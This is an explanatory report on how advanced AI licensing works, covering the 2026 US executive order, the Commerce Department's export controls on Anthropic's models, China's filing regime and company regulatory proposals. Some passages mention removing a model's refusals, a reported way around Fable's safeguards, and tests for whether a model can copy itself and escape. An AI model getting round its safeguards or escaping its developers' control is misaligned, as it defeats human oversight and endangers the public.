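# Licensing advanced AI: who decides which systems are covered and who certifies the evaluators

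## What a license controls and where the power in it lies

A license is official permission to do something that would be illegal without it. Drivers, doctors and banks need one. Since 2023, lawmakers, officials and AI companies have argued over whether developers of the most capable AI systems should need one too. A company could then release a powerful model only with official permission or after a certified test. Supporters hope licensing would catch dangerous systems before the public can use them, while opponents expect it to cause delays and keep new companies out of the market.

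How a licensing regime works in practice depends mostly on who defines which systems and developers it covers and who decides whose evaluations count. A strict standard achieves little if the definition is so narrow that it covers almost nobody, or if the recognized evaluators pass every model they see. Who counts as an evaluator became a practical matter in December 2026, when six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

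The word "license" is a poor guide to where these powers lie. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, determine which AI systems are "covered frontier models", and it invites developers to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. In June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation described this as a de facto preapproval regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The liberal Center for American Progress reached much the same view in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

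California's AB 1405 has the opposite mismatch, in that it effectively licenses AI auditors but calls the system a "registry" (text and drafts collected by the news organization CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct the audits that the law covers, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

### Instruments that resemble a license

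US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to figures cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media describe all of these bills as "AI legislation". The policy tools available to lawmakers differ mainly in what they allow an authority to refuse.

Registration is a duty to notify an authority or enrol with it. In principle, the authority cannot refuse. In Britain, for example, anyone who opens a café must register it with the local council, which cannot reject the application. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information, such as the nutrition table on a box of cereal, and leaves readers to judge it.

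Certification is a formal statement by an evaluator that a product, process or firm meets a standard. For example, an inspector visits an orchard and certifies that its apples are organic. A grower without the certificate may still sell apples, but not as organic. Accreditation is a formal finding that an evaluator is competent and independent enough to certify others. The Department of Agriculture makes that finding for organic food in the United States. Some AI laws call accreditation "licensing" or "designation".

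Pre-market approval is permission to sell one product. A drug company that already sells twenty medicines still needs approval for the twenty-first. A license can instead be given to a firm or a person. A driver who has passed the test, for example, may drive any ordinary car until the authority revokes the license. Under pre-market approval for AI, the regulator would approve or reject every covered model. If it licensed developers instead, each licensed developer could release a series of models under the same license.

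In practice these categories overlap. Certification becomes a license once a law forbids sale without the certificate, so the test is what happens to someone who proceeds without one. SB 813, the companion law to AB 1405, has a state agency designate private evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it imposes no consequence on developers who build or deploy an AI system without engaging one (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, therefore describes it as a voluntary framework.

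A full licensing regime requires much more of the state. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), says a government would need, among other things, a dedicated agency, clear eligibility criteria and standards for pre-market evaluation. It estimates that these would take months, if not years, to establish.

### What the rules cover and what an evaluator examines

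Most proposals target frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. That category shifts as the technology advances, but a law needs a test that a company can apply to itself. Lawmakers have often used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training means running large amounts of data through a model and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations to train.

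Training compute has the advantage that a developer knows the figure before training starts. However, it measures effort, which is an imperfect sign of danger. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, treats compute as a screen and warns against using it as a definition of risk. Developers can plan a training run to stay just under a threshold. Better algorithms extract more capability from the same number of operations, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do after the main run.

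An evaluator can examine the model or the company. In a capability evaluation, the evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software, and records how often it succeeds and under what conditions. In a compliance audit, the auditor reads documents, questions staff and compares what the company did with what the law and its own safety policy required. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a guide to auditing under the European Union's then-proposed AI Act, explains that both exist because some legal duties concern an organization's conduct and others concern a system's technical properties.

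SB 315, a bill that the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, takes the audit approach. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an outside auditor must report each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, list material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

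An examination can assess a company's AI models or its internal controls, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. It may follow its safety policy fully and still build a model that helps attackers, or ignore the policy and build a harmless one. California's lawmakers switched from examining models to examining controls while they were drafting SB 813. An earlier version defined a covered audit as a check on whether an AI system or model meets minimum safety, reliability and security requirements. The final text defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law.

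### The chain of authority

Between a legislature and a released model lie several decisions, and different people can hold each of them.

In the United States, an agency can forbid something only if a statute authorizes it. According to an analysis at Just Security, a law and policy site, the administration could not lawfully have written mandatory licensing into the 2026 order without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Officials can also stretch an older law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models, although those rules were a strained fit, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

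A legislature can define which systems are covered in the statute, as Illinois did with a revenue figure, or leave the definition to an official. Executive Order 14409 does not define a covered frontier model and leaves that to the NSA director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An official can respond faster than a legislature when the technology changes, but this makes coverage less predictable. De Mooy argues that a developer should be able to tell before a training run ends whether the government will review the result.

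Whoever writes the standard decides how much help with a cyberattack is too much and what evidence settles the question. Under the executive order, federal departments develop a classified benchmarking process. In California, the evaluators do much of this work. An applicant for IVO status proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the state agency judges whether they are good enough.

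**Accrediting the evaluators.** Several California bills included a requirement for AI audits, but none became law with it intact. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this mainly to the lack of a framework for who may audit, by what standards and with what independence. It based that conclusion partly on a letter in which business groups called the existing AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Existing and proposed schemes differ on who approves the evaluators. California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have them licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. In the European Union, national authorities accredit the independent third parties that assess high-risk systems,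 according to *Auditing of AI* (2024).

In testing, evaluators can find only what they have access to. The draft federal bill would require large developers to give IVOs timely access to unredacted materials, personnel and records.

**Deciding on release.** An evaluator's report may go to the developer, which then decides for itself whether to release the model, or to an authority that can refuse release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that a qualified third party should test models above a compute threshold, and that release "should be blocked or reversed" if a model falls short. It also matters whether a model can be released if the review period ends without a decision. De Mooy wants the rules to make release the default.

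**Suspending or revoking.** An authority may withdraw a model's permission or an evaluator's standing. For evaluators, SB 813 requires the California agency to consider grounds including false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

If no court can review a decision, whoever made it has the final say. Executive Order 14409 creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar concern about an earlier version of SB 813, which left unclear whether the new standards would go through the state's usual process of public comment and judicial review.

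The choice of who accredits the evaluators can determine whether a model is released, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose a statute forbids the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. A company called Larkspur has a model that refuses such requests, but a skilled user can remove the refusals in an afternoon. If a public agency accredits the evaluators and accepts only those who test a model with its refusals removed, they find that the model guides novices through several difficult steps, and the statute bars its release. If the legislature instead gives accreditation to a council that the developers fund, and the council accepts evaluators who test the model as customers will receive it, they see the model refuse, and it goes on sale. The outcomes differ even though the statute and the model are the same and all the evaluators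 are honest.

Early AI versions of SB 813 gave the power to designate private evaluators to the Attorney General, later ones gave it to a new commission, and the final law gives it to the Government Operations Agency. Nobody can isolate the effect of these transfers, because the legal value of a favorable assessment fell over the same period. Certification was at first a defense against liability for harm, then a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and in the final law an audit is only relevant evidence.

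Companies have good reason to care who controls each part of the licensing process. Regulatory capture, the bending of regulation toward the interests of the firms it regulates, can happen without bribery. Regulators who depend on an industry for technical knowledge, and perhaps for their next job, can come to share its view of what is reasonable. Capture can also work through rules that look strict. AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, published a commentary arguing that established developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost of pre-release approval far more easily than startups can, and noting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Stanford HAI also warns that licensing could consolidate market power among a few well-resourced companies. These predictions are based on incentives, and they apply to the less visible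 decisions too. A company that loses the public argument over the standard may still get its way, with less public attention, on who counts as a competent evaluator.

### Five views and four disputes

There are five competing views on who should control licensing. Under one, executive officials, who have access to secret intelligence about threats and can act within days, would decide which systems need a license and which receive one. Others want a specialized public agency to test models before release, much as aviation regulators examine aircraft. A third group would have the state license private evaluators to do the testing. A more industry-led proposal is a self-regulatory organization, which companies fund to make and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. Opponents of licensing would not require permission in advance and would deal with harms by other means.

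Writers on AI licensing disagree on four points. The first is how to define the covered systems and who may change that definition. The second is what to learn from aircraft, medical devices and EU product law, where regulators have delegated certification to others. The third is whether an evaluator can stay independent of the company that pays it, and the fourth is whether licensing would strengthen the companies that already lead the market.

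## Approval by executive officials: the United States and China

A government can let executive officials, such as those in a security agency, trade department or internet regulator, decide both which AI systems the rules cover and whether those systems can be released. In the United States, such an arrangement developed in the summer of 2026 through an executive order, a letter to one company and a request to another. China has had one, with published rules, since 2023.

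The main argument for approval by executive officials is speed. An official who already has the power can act the same day. Congress can take years to pass a law, and an agency that writes a regulation normally has to publish a draft and consider comments.

Officials may also know things they cannot share. Suppose the NSA intercepts messages showing that a criminal gang has found a way around a new model's safeguards and plans to use the model against hospitals. The agency could not publish the messages without revealing how it got them, and an outside evaluator without a security clearance would not see them. Secrecy also helps in testing, because a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to answer them.

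Discretion also helps with dangers that no legislature foresaw. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws, no federal statute required testing such a model before release. The Center for American Progress harshly criticizes what followed, but it accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a model that threatens national security, and it says another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

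### The order of June 2, 2026

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides whether a model is a covered frontier model after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The Federal Register text bases that decision on "advanced cyber capabilities" alone, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

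The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the classified tests and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it next. An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days of access instead of 30. Trump dropped that draft over fears that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

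The 30 days end with release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long only those partners may have access to a model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

Trump cited no particular statute, only his general authority under the Constitution and the laws of the United States. That authority lets him direct federal agencies and invite companies to cooperate, but a developer that declined would break no law. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers stay out. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, so it is unclear who will pay for some of the work.

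One writer at Just Security called the government benchmark a "sturdy foundation" for reviewing frontier models but regretted that the administration would not make review binding. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the order is vague about how officials will choose models for scrutiny.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

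Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a mandatory power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the public version of Mythos). The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in the nonprofit's lawsuit for records on the government's AI reviews. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

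The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public draft or comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, but had never used one to cut off every foreign national.

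This was a license in the strict sense, because supplying the models to a foreigner without permission became unlawful. Commerce was relying on a different law, so the requirement did not contradict the executive order, which disclaims licensing authority only for its own section on frontier models.

It is doubtful that the law covers an AI model on a company's own servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the provisions cited in the letter. One concerns exports for military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter nevertheless covered all foreign nationals, so a Canadian accountant also lost access. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Commerce also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.

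Export controls also apply only when there is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS has usually understood a release as the transfer of something that reveals the technology, such as source code, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Fable users see the model's answers, not its parameters or code. Commerce could argue that the answers still reveal the technology, because a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the same rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

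Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more generous to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and he argued that a model's answers might count if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He wrote this on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published Commerce's letter. The letter imposed the license requirement on the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers, so his more promising theory does not fit it. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

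The facts were also disputed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases.

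The episode supports the argument from speed, since the models were offline within hours. It gives less support to the argument from secret intelligence. The reported warning came from a company, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given evidence only verbally. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders cannot tell.

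Commerce and Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks. Mythos became available again first, to a group of trusted partners that neither side named, and Protect Democracy says the controls were fully lifted on June 30. In mid-July, however, S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as only partial. Meanwhile, the company Legion LegalTech had sued over the directive, arguing among other things that the models' output is informational material that the government may not restrict.

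### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

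Officials used no formal legal power in this case. They issued no public order, and the executive order gave them no authority to delay a release. Because the government issued no formal decision, OpenAI had little to challenge in court.

OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July, a member of a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers ignore the executive order's process, and that companies now know this, S&P Global reported. His answer is the best evidence that the framework is less voluntary than its text suggests, because the threat came from the official who can send the letters.

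### What is known of the framework

On August 3 the White House said that it had completed the framework on time but would not say what it contained. The order classifies the tests and threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that just because a document is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4 officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

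Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people familiar with that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that it covers closed models that show state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Companies are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments where even the developer's employees have limited access.

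Excluding open-weight models is odd for a national security framework, because it also exempts the strongest Chinese models, such as those of DeepSeek and Alibaba. The exclusion may not help American open-weight developers either. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on September 1. Semafor reported that that month more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) lists signatories ranging from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to R Street, a free-market think tank.

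On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to supply an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. According to the index, the framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government now claims a national security exemption for the framework, although Protect Democracy had argued that the text appeared to be unclassified, since officials had shared it with private companies.

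Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited preview and five weeks before the framework. Officials were therefore approving recipients before they had finished the rules for doing so. According to the index, the names come from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed their own customers and the government cleared them.

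Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal authority behind the framework. The government pointed to a draft executive order from May 24, which it is also withholding. A draft order cannot give the government power over private companies, although its text might identify a statute that does. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy.

### Licensing without law

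The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. That description fits some steps better than others. Anthropic needed a license in June, though the legal authority for requiring one was doubtful. OpenAI didn't need one, but it had reason to fear a similar letter if it went ahead. Outsiders can't yet judge the August framework because only the government and the companies have seen it. A company could settle much of the argument by refusing to take part and releasing a covered model anyway, since Commerce would have to either accept the release or defend its reading of the law.

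The same secrecy makes favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excludes the Democratic National Committee. It also suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that even a well-intentioned regulatory choke point becomes a political tool for a later administration. Early access also has commercial value, so leaving a company off the list of partners could hurt it even if no one means to punish it.

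Critics see Anthropic as the likely first victim of retaliation. In February the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract limits on the use of its models in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation unconstitutional. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated, and Rozenshtein cited reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. These events suggest retaliation but do not prove it. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, and officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to restrict its next model.

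The administration rejects the charge. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and repeats the order's disclaimer of licensing. In a social media post, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models because doing so would chill free speech and innovation.

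A member of the House committee asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler said the June letter was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call. He said that CAISI assesses models and that an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that an ordinary license application involves. He expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

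Kessler's reply explains how Commerce could move quickly, but it also shows how few people had to agree. A ban on a product with hundreds of millions of users received less outside review than a routine application to export a controlled machine.

Expertise is another weak point, because the executive branch's claim to decide depends on having people who can test these models. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies in charge of the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials since Trump took office, according to the Brennan Center. The NSA escaped deep cuts but lost its leadership in a political purge in 2025.

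Most proposed remedies would keep an emergency power but limit it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, provided that the executive disclosed the action, the company could challenge it in court, and perhaps Congress could overrule it. The Brennan Center wants Congress to establish testing standards and a clear line of responsibility.

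These limits would have changed the events of June. If Anthropic was right that Fable and GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, published criteria would have forced Commerce to explain why Fable failed a standard that GPT-5.5 met. A fixed term would have required Commerce to justify any extension. In court, a judge could have examined secret evidence in private, as judges already do in other national security cases.

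Published criteria are easier to game, but the government could reduce that risk by keeping the test questions secret while publishing the procedure and the kinds of danger it looks for. Keeping the tests secure doesn't require hiding who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can appeal.

### China's filing regime

China publishes much more of its procedure. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally or a laboratory that never offers one to the Chinese public. Coverage therefore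 depends on who can use a service, regardless of the computing power used to build it.

Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. Regulators have applied this phrase broadly, to most chatbots that are open to the public.

The developer starts with the assessment, which it can carry out itself or give to an outside firm. A technical committee on cybersecurity standards published detailed requirements in early 2024, and a national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on them. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of them. The model must also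 refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit is meant to stop developers from passing by making a model refuse everything.

The developer then submits its assessment to the provincial branch of the CAC, along with material such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords. Officials there review the file, test the model and pass the application to the national office for further review. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. A service that passes receives a filing number and a place on a public list. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

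The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 at the end of March 2025, and has added more since. It does not publish the number of applications that failed or that developers withdrew, so nobody can calculate a rejection rate.

China's older rules for recommendation algorithms work much like an ordinary registration, since a company files within ten working days after it starts offering the service. For generative AI, officials expect companies to complete the filing before the public launch, and they can withhold the filing number. Baidu, for example, showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first group of companies received approval. The generative AI filing is a license when judged by what happens to a company that proceeds without it, because regulators can order a provider that breaks the rules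 to suspend its service and can have noncompliant foreign services blocked.

Chinese law probably explains the milder name. Under the Administrative Licensing Law of 2003, ministries and regulators cannot create a new license through their own rules. That power belongs mainly to the national legislature and the State Council, China's cabinet. The CAC and its partner agencies issued the 2023 measures themselves, so they could require a filing but not a license. American officials faced a similar limit when they disclaimed licensing in June 2026. In both countries, the executive obtained much of the effect of a license without the legislation that a formal license would need.

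The American tests concern hacking, while much of the Chinese assessment concerns what a model says about politics. Chinese developers can read the pass marks in advance, but American developers outside the small group that officials have briefed cannot. However, Chinese developers do not know which questions Chinese officials will ask, and the 2023 measures set no deadline for the officials' review. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that the company's model failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

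## A public agency that tests models before release

In both the United States and China, officials gained power over releases without a formal licensing law. Others want Congress to pass a law first, creating a specialized agency or strengthening an existing one to test frontier models before the public can use them. The agency would publish its standards, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. Supporters usually point to aircraft and medicines. A federal agency must approve a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it, and a new medicine before a drug company can sell it.

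### How aircraft and medicines win approval

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which approves the design. The two sides first agree on which safety rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one. If the aircraft has a new feature that the existing rules do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then carries out engineering analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. Many of the standards are numerical. The wing, for example, must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. After the FAA approves the design, the company needs a separate approval to manufacture it, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate. The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees.

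A drug company starts with laboratory and animal tests and then notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it wants to test the drug in people. The company may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Trials usually have three phases, which grow from a few dozen people to hundreds and often thousands. Most drugs fail at some stage. For those that succeed, the company submits its data, which must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months, but if the review runs late, the drug stays off the market.

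Under a 1938 law, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept the application from taking effect by repeatedly asking for more data. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug can't be sold until the FDA approves it.

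For both aircraft and drugs, the company has the burden of proof. The regulator can refuse a product because the evidence is incomplete, without showing that the product is dangerous. Both agencies can also act after approval. The FAA can suspend or revoke a certificate or ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval after offering the company a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend approval immediately if the drug is an imminent hazard.

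### From Altman's testimony to a Senate bill

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licenses. He also recommended audits by independent experts and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told the same hearing that he wanted a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment.

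The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a one-page framework that September. It proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework set no passing standard for the tests.

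Two years later the senators introduced a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department has some experience with secret and dangerous technology, since it runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

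Under the bill, a developer could not deploy a covered model without taking part in the program and giving the department the information it requested, but the model would not need a passing result. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

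By then Altman had changed his position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI's next detailed proposal called for the government to test models but not to approve them.

### Two company designs from June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for federal regulation eight days apart. Both companies want mandatory rules for the most capable models and some outside evaluation. They disagree on whether the government should be able to stop a release.

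In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He argues that transparency laws were the right choice while the risks were still vague, because early rules might have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now considers the risks concrete enough for binding rules modeled on those of agencies such as the FAA. He proposes third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could authorize and inspect a private organization that does.

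The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) released with the essay is less like the FAA. It covers developers that exceed set thresholds for compute and for either revenue or research spending. These developers must test their own models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. Starting within six months of the law's enactment, they must also regularly engage an independent evaluator, who sees the unredacted report, examines the most capable models and publishes a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims, or that there is none.

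A government agency then looks for one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more covered models until it fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents these powers as options that lawmakers can combine.

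Under this procedure, developers do not have to wait for approval. The outside review follows a regular schedule and need not come before each release, so a company could launch a much stronger model a month after a favorable review. It would have to publish a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks, but it would write the card itself. The framework therefore lets the government stop releases but does not require developers to get a license. Amodei's essay comes closer to a license, since it calls for mandatory testing and for the government to block models that fall short.

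The framework also includes ways to prevent abuse of the agency's power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue before imposing a penalty, with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent danger. They could also allow it to act only on the four violations, and not on its own assessment of risk. The choice of evaluator would then be decisive. If an evaluator approved a model that the agency's own scientists considered dangerous, the agency could act only by showing that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access, or that a required document was missing.

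OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI do the testing. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

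Other parts of the blueprint add some pressure. A third party would audit each large developer's compliance every year, and organizations certified by CAISI would periodically make technical assessments. Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not gone through a recognized safety evaluation. That restriction would matter to a company that sells to the Pentagon, but much less to one that sells mostly to consumers.

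| | New aircraft type | New medicine | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The manufacturer, with FAA checks | The drug company; the FDA reviews the data | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, then CAISI |
| Who decides on release? | The FAA | The FDA | The developer, unless the agency or a court intervenes | The developer |
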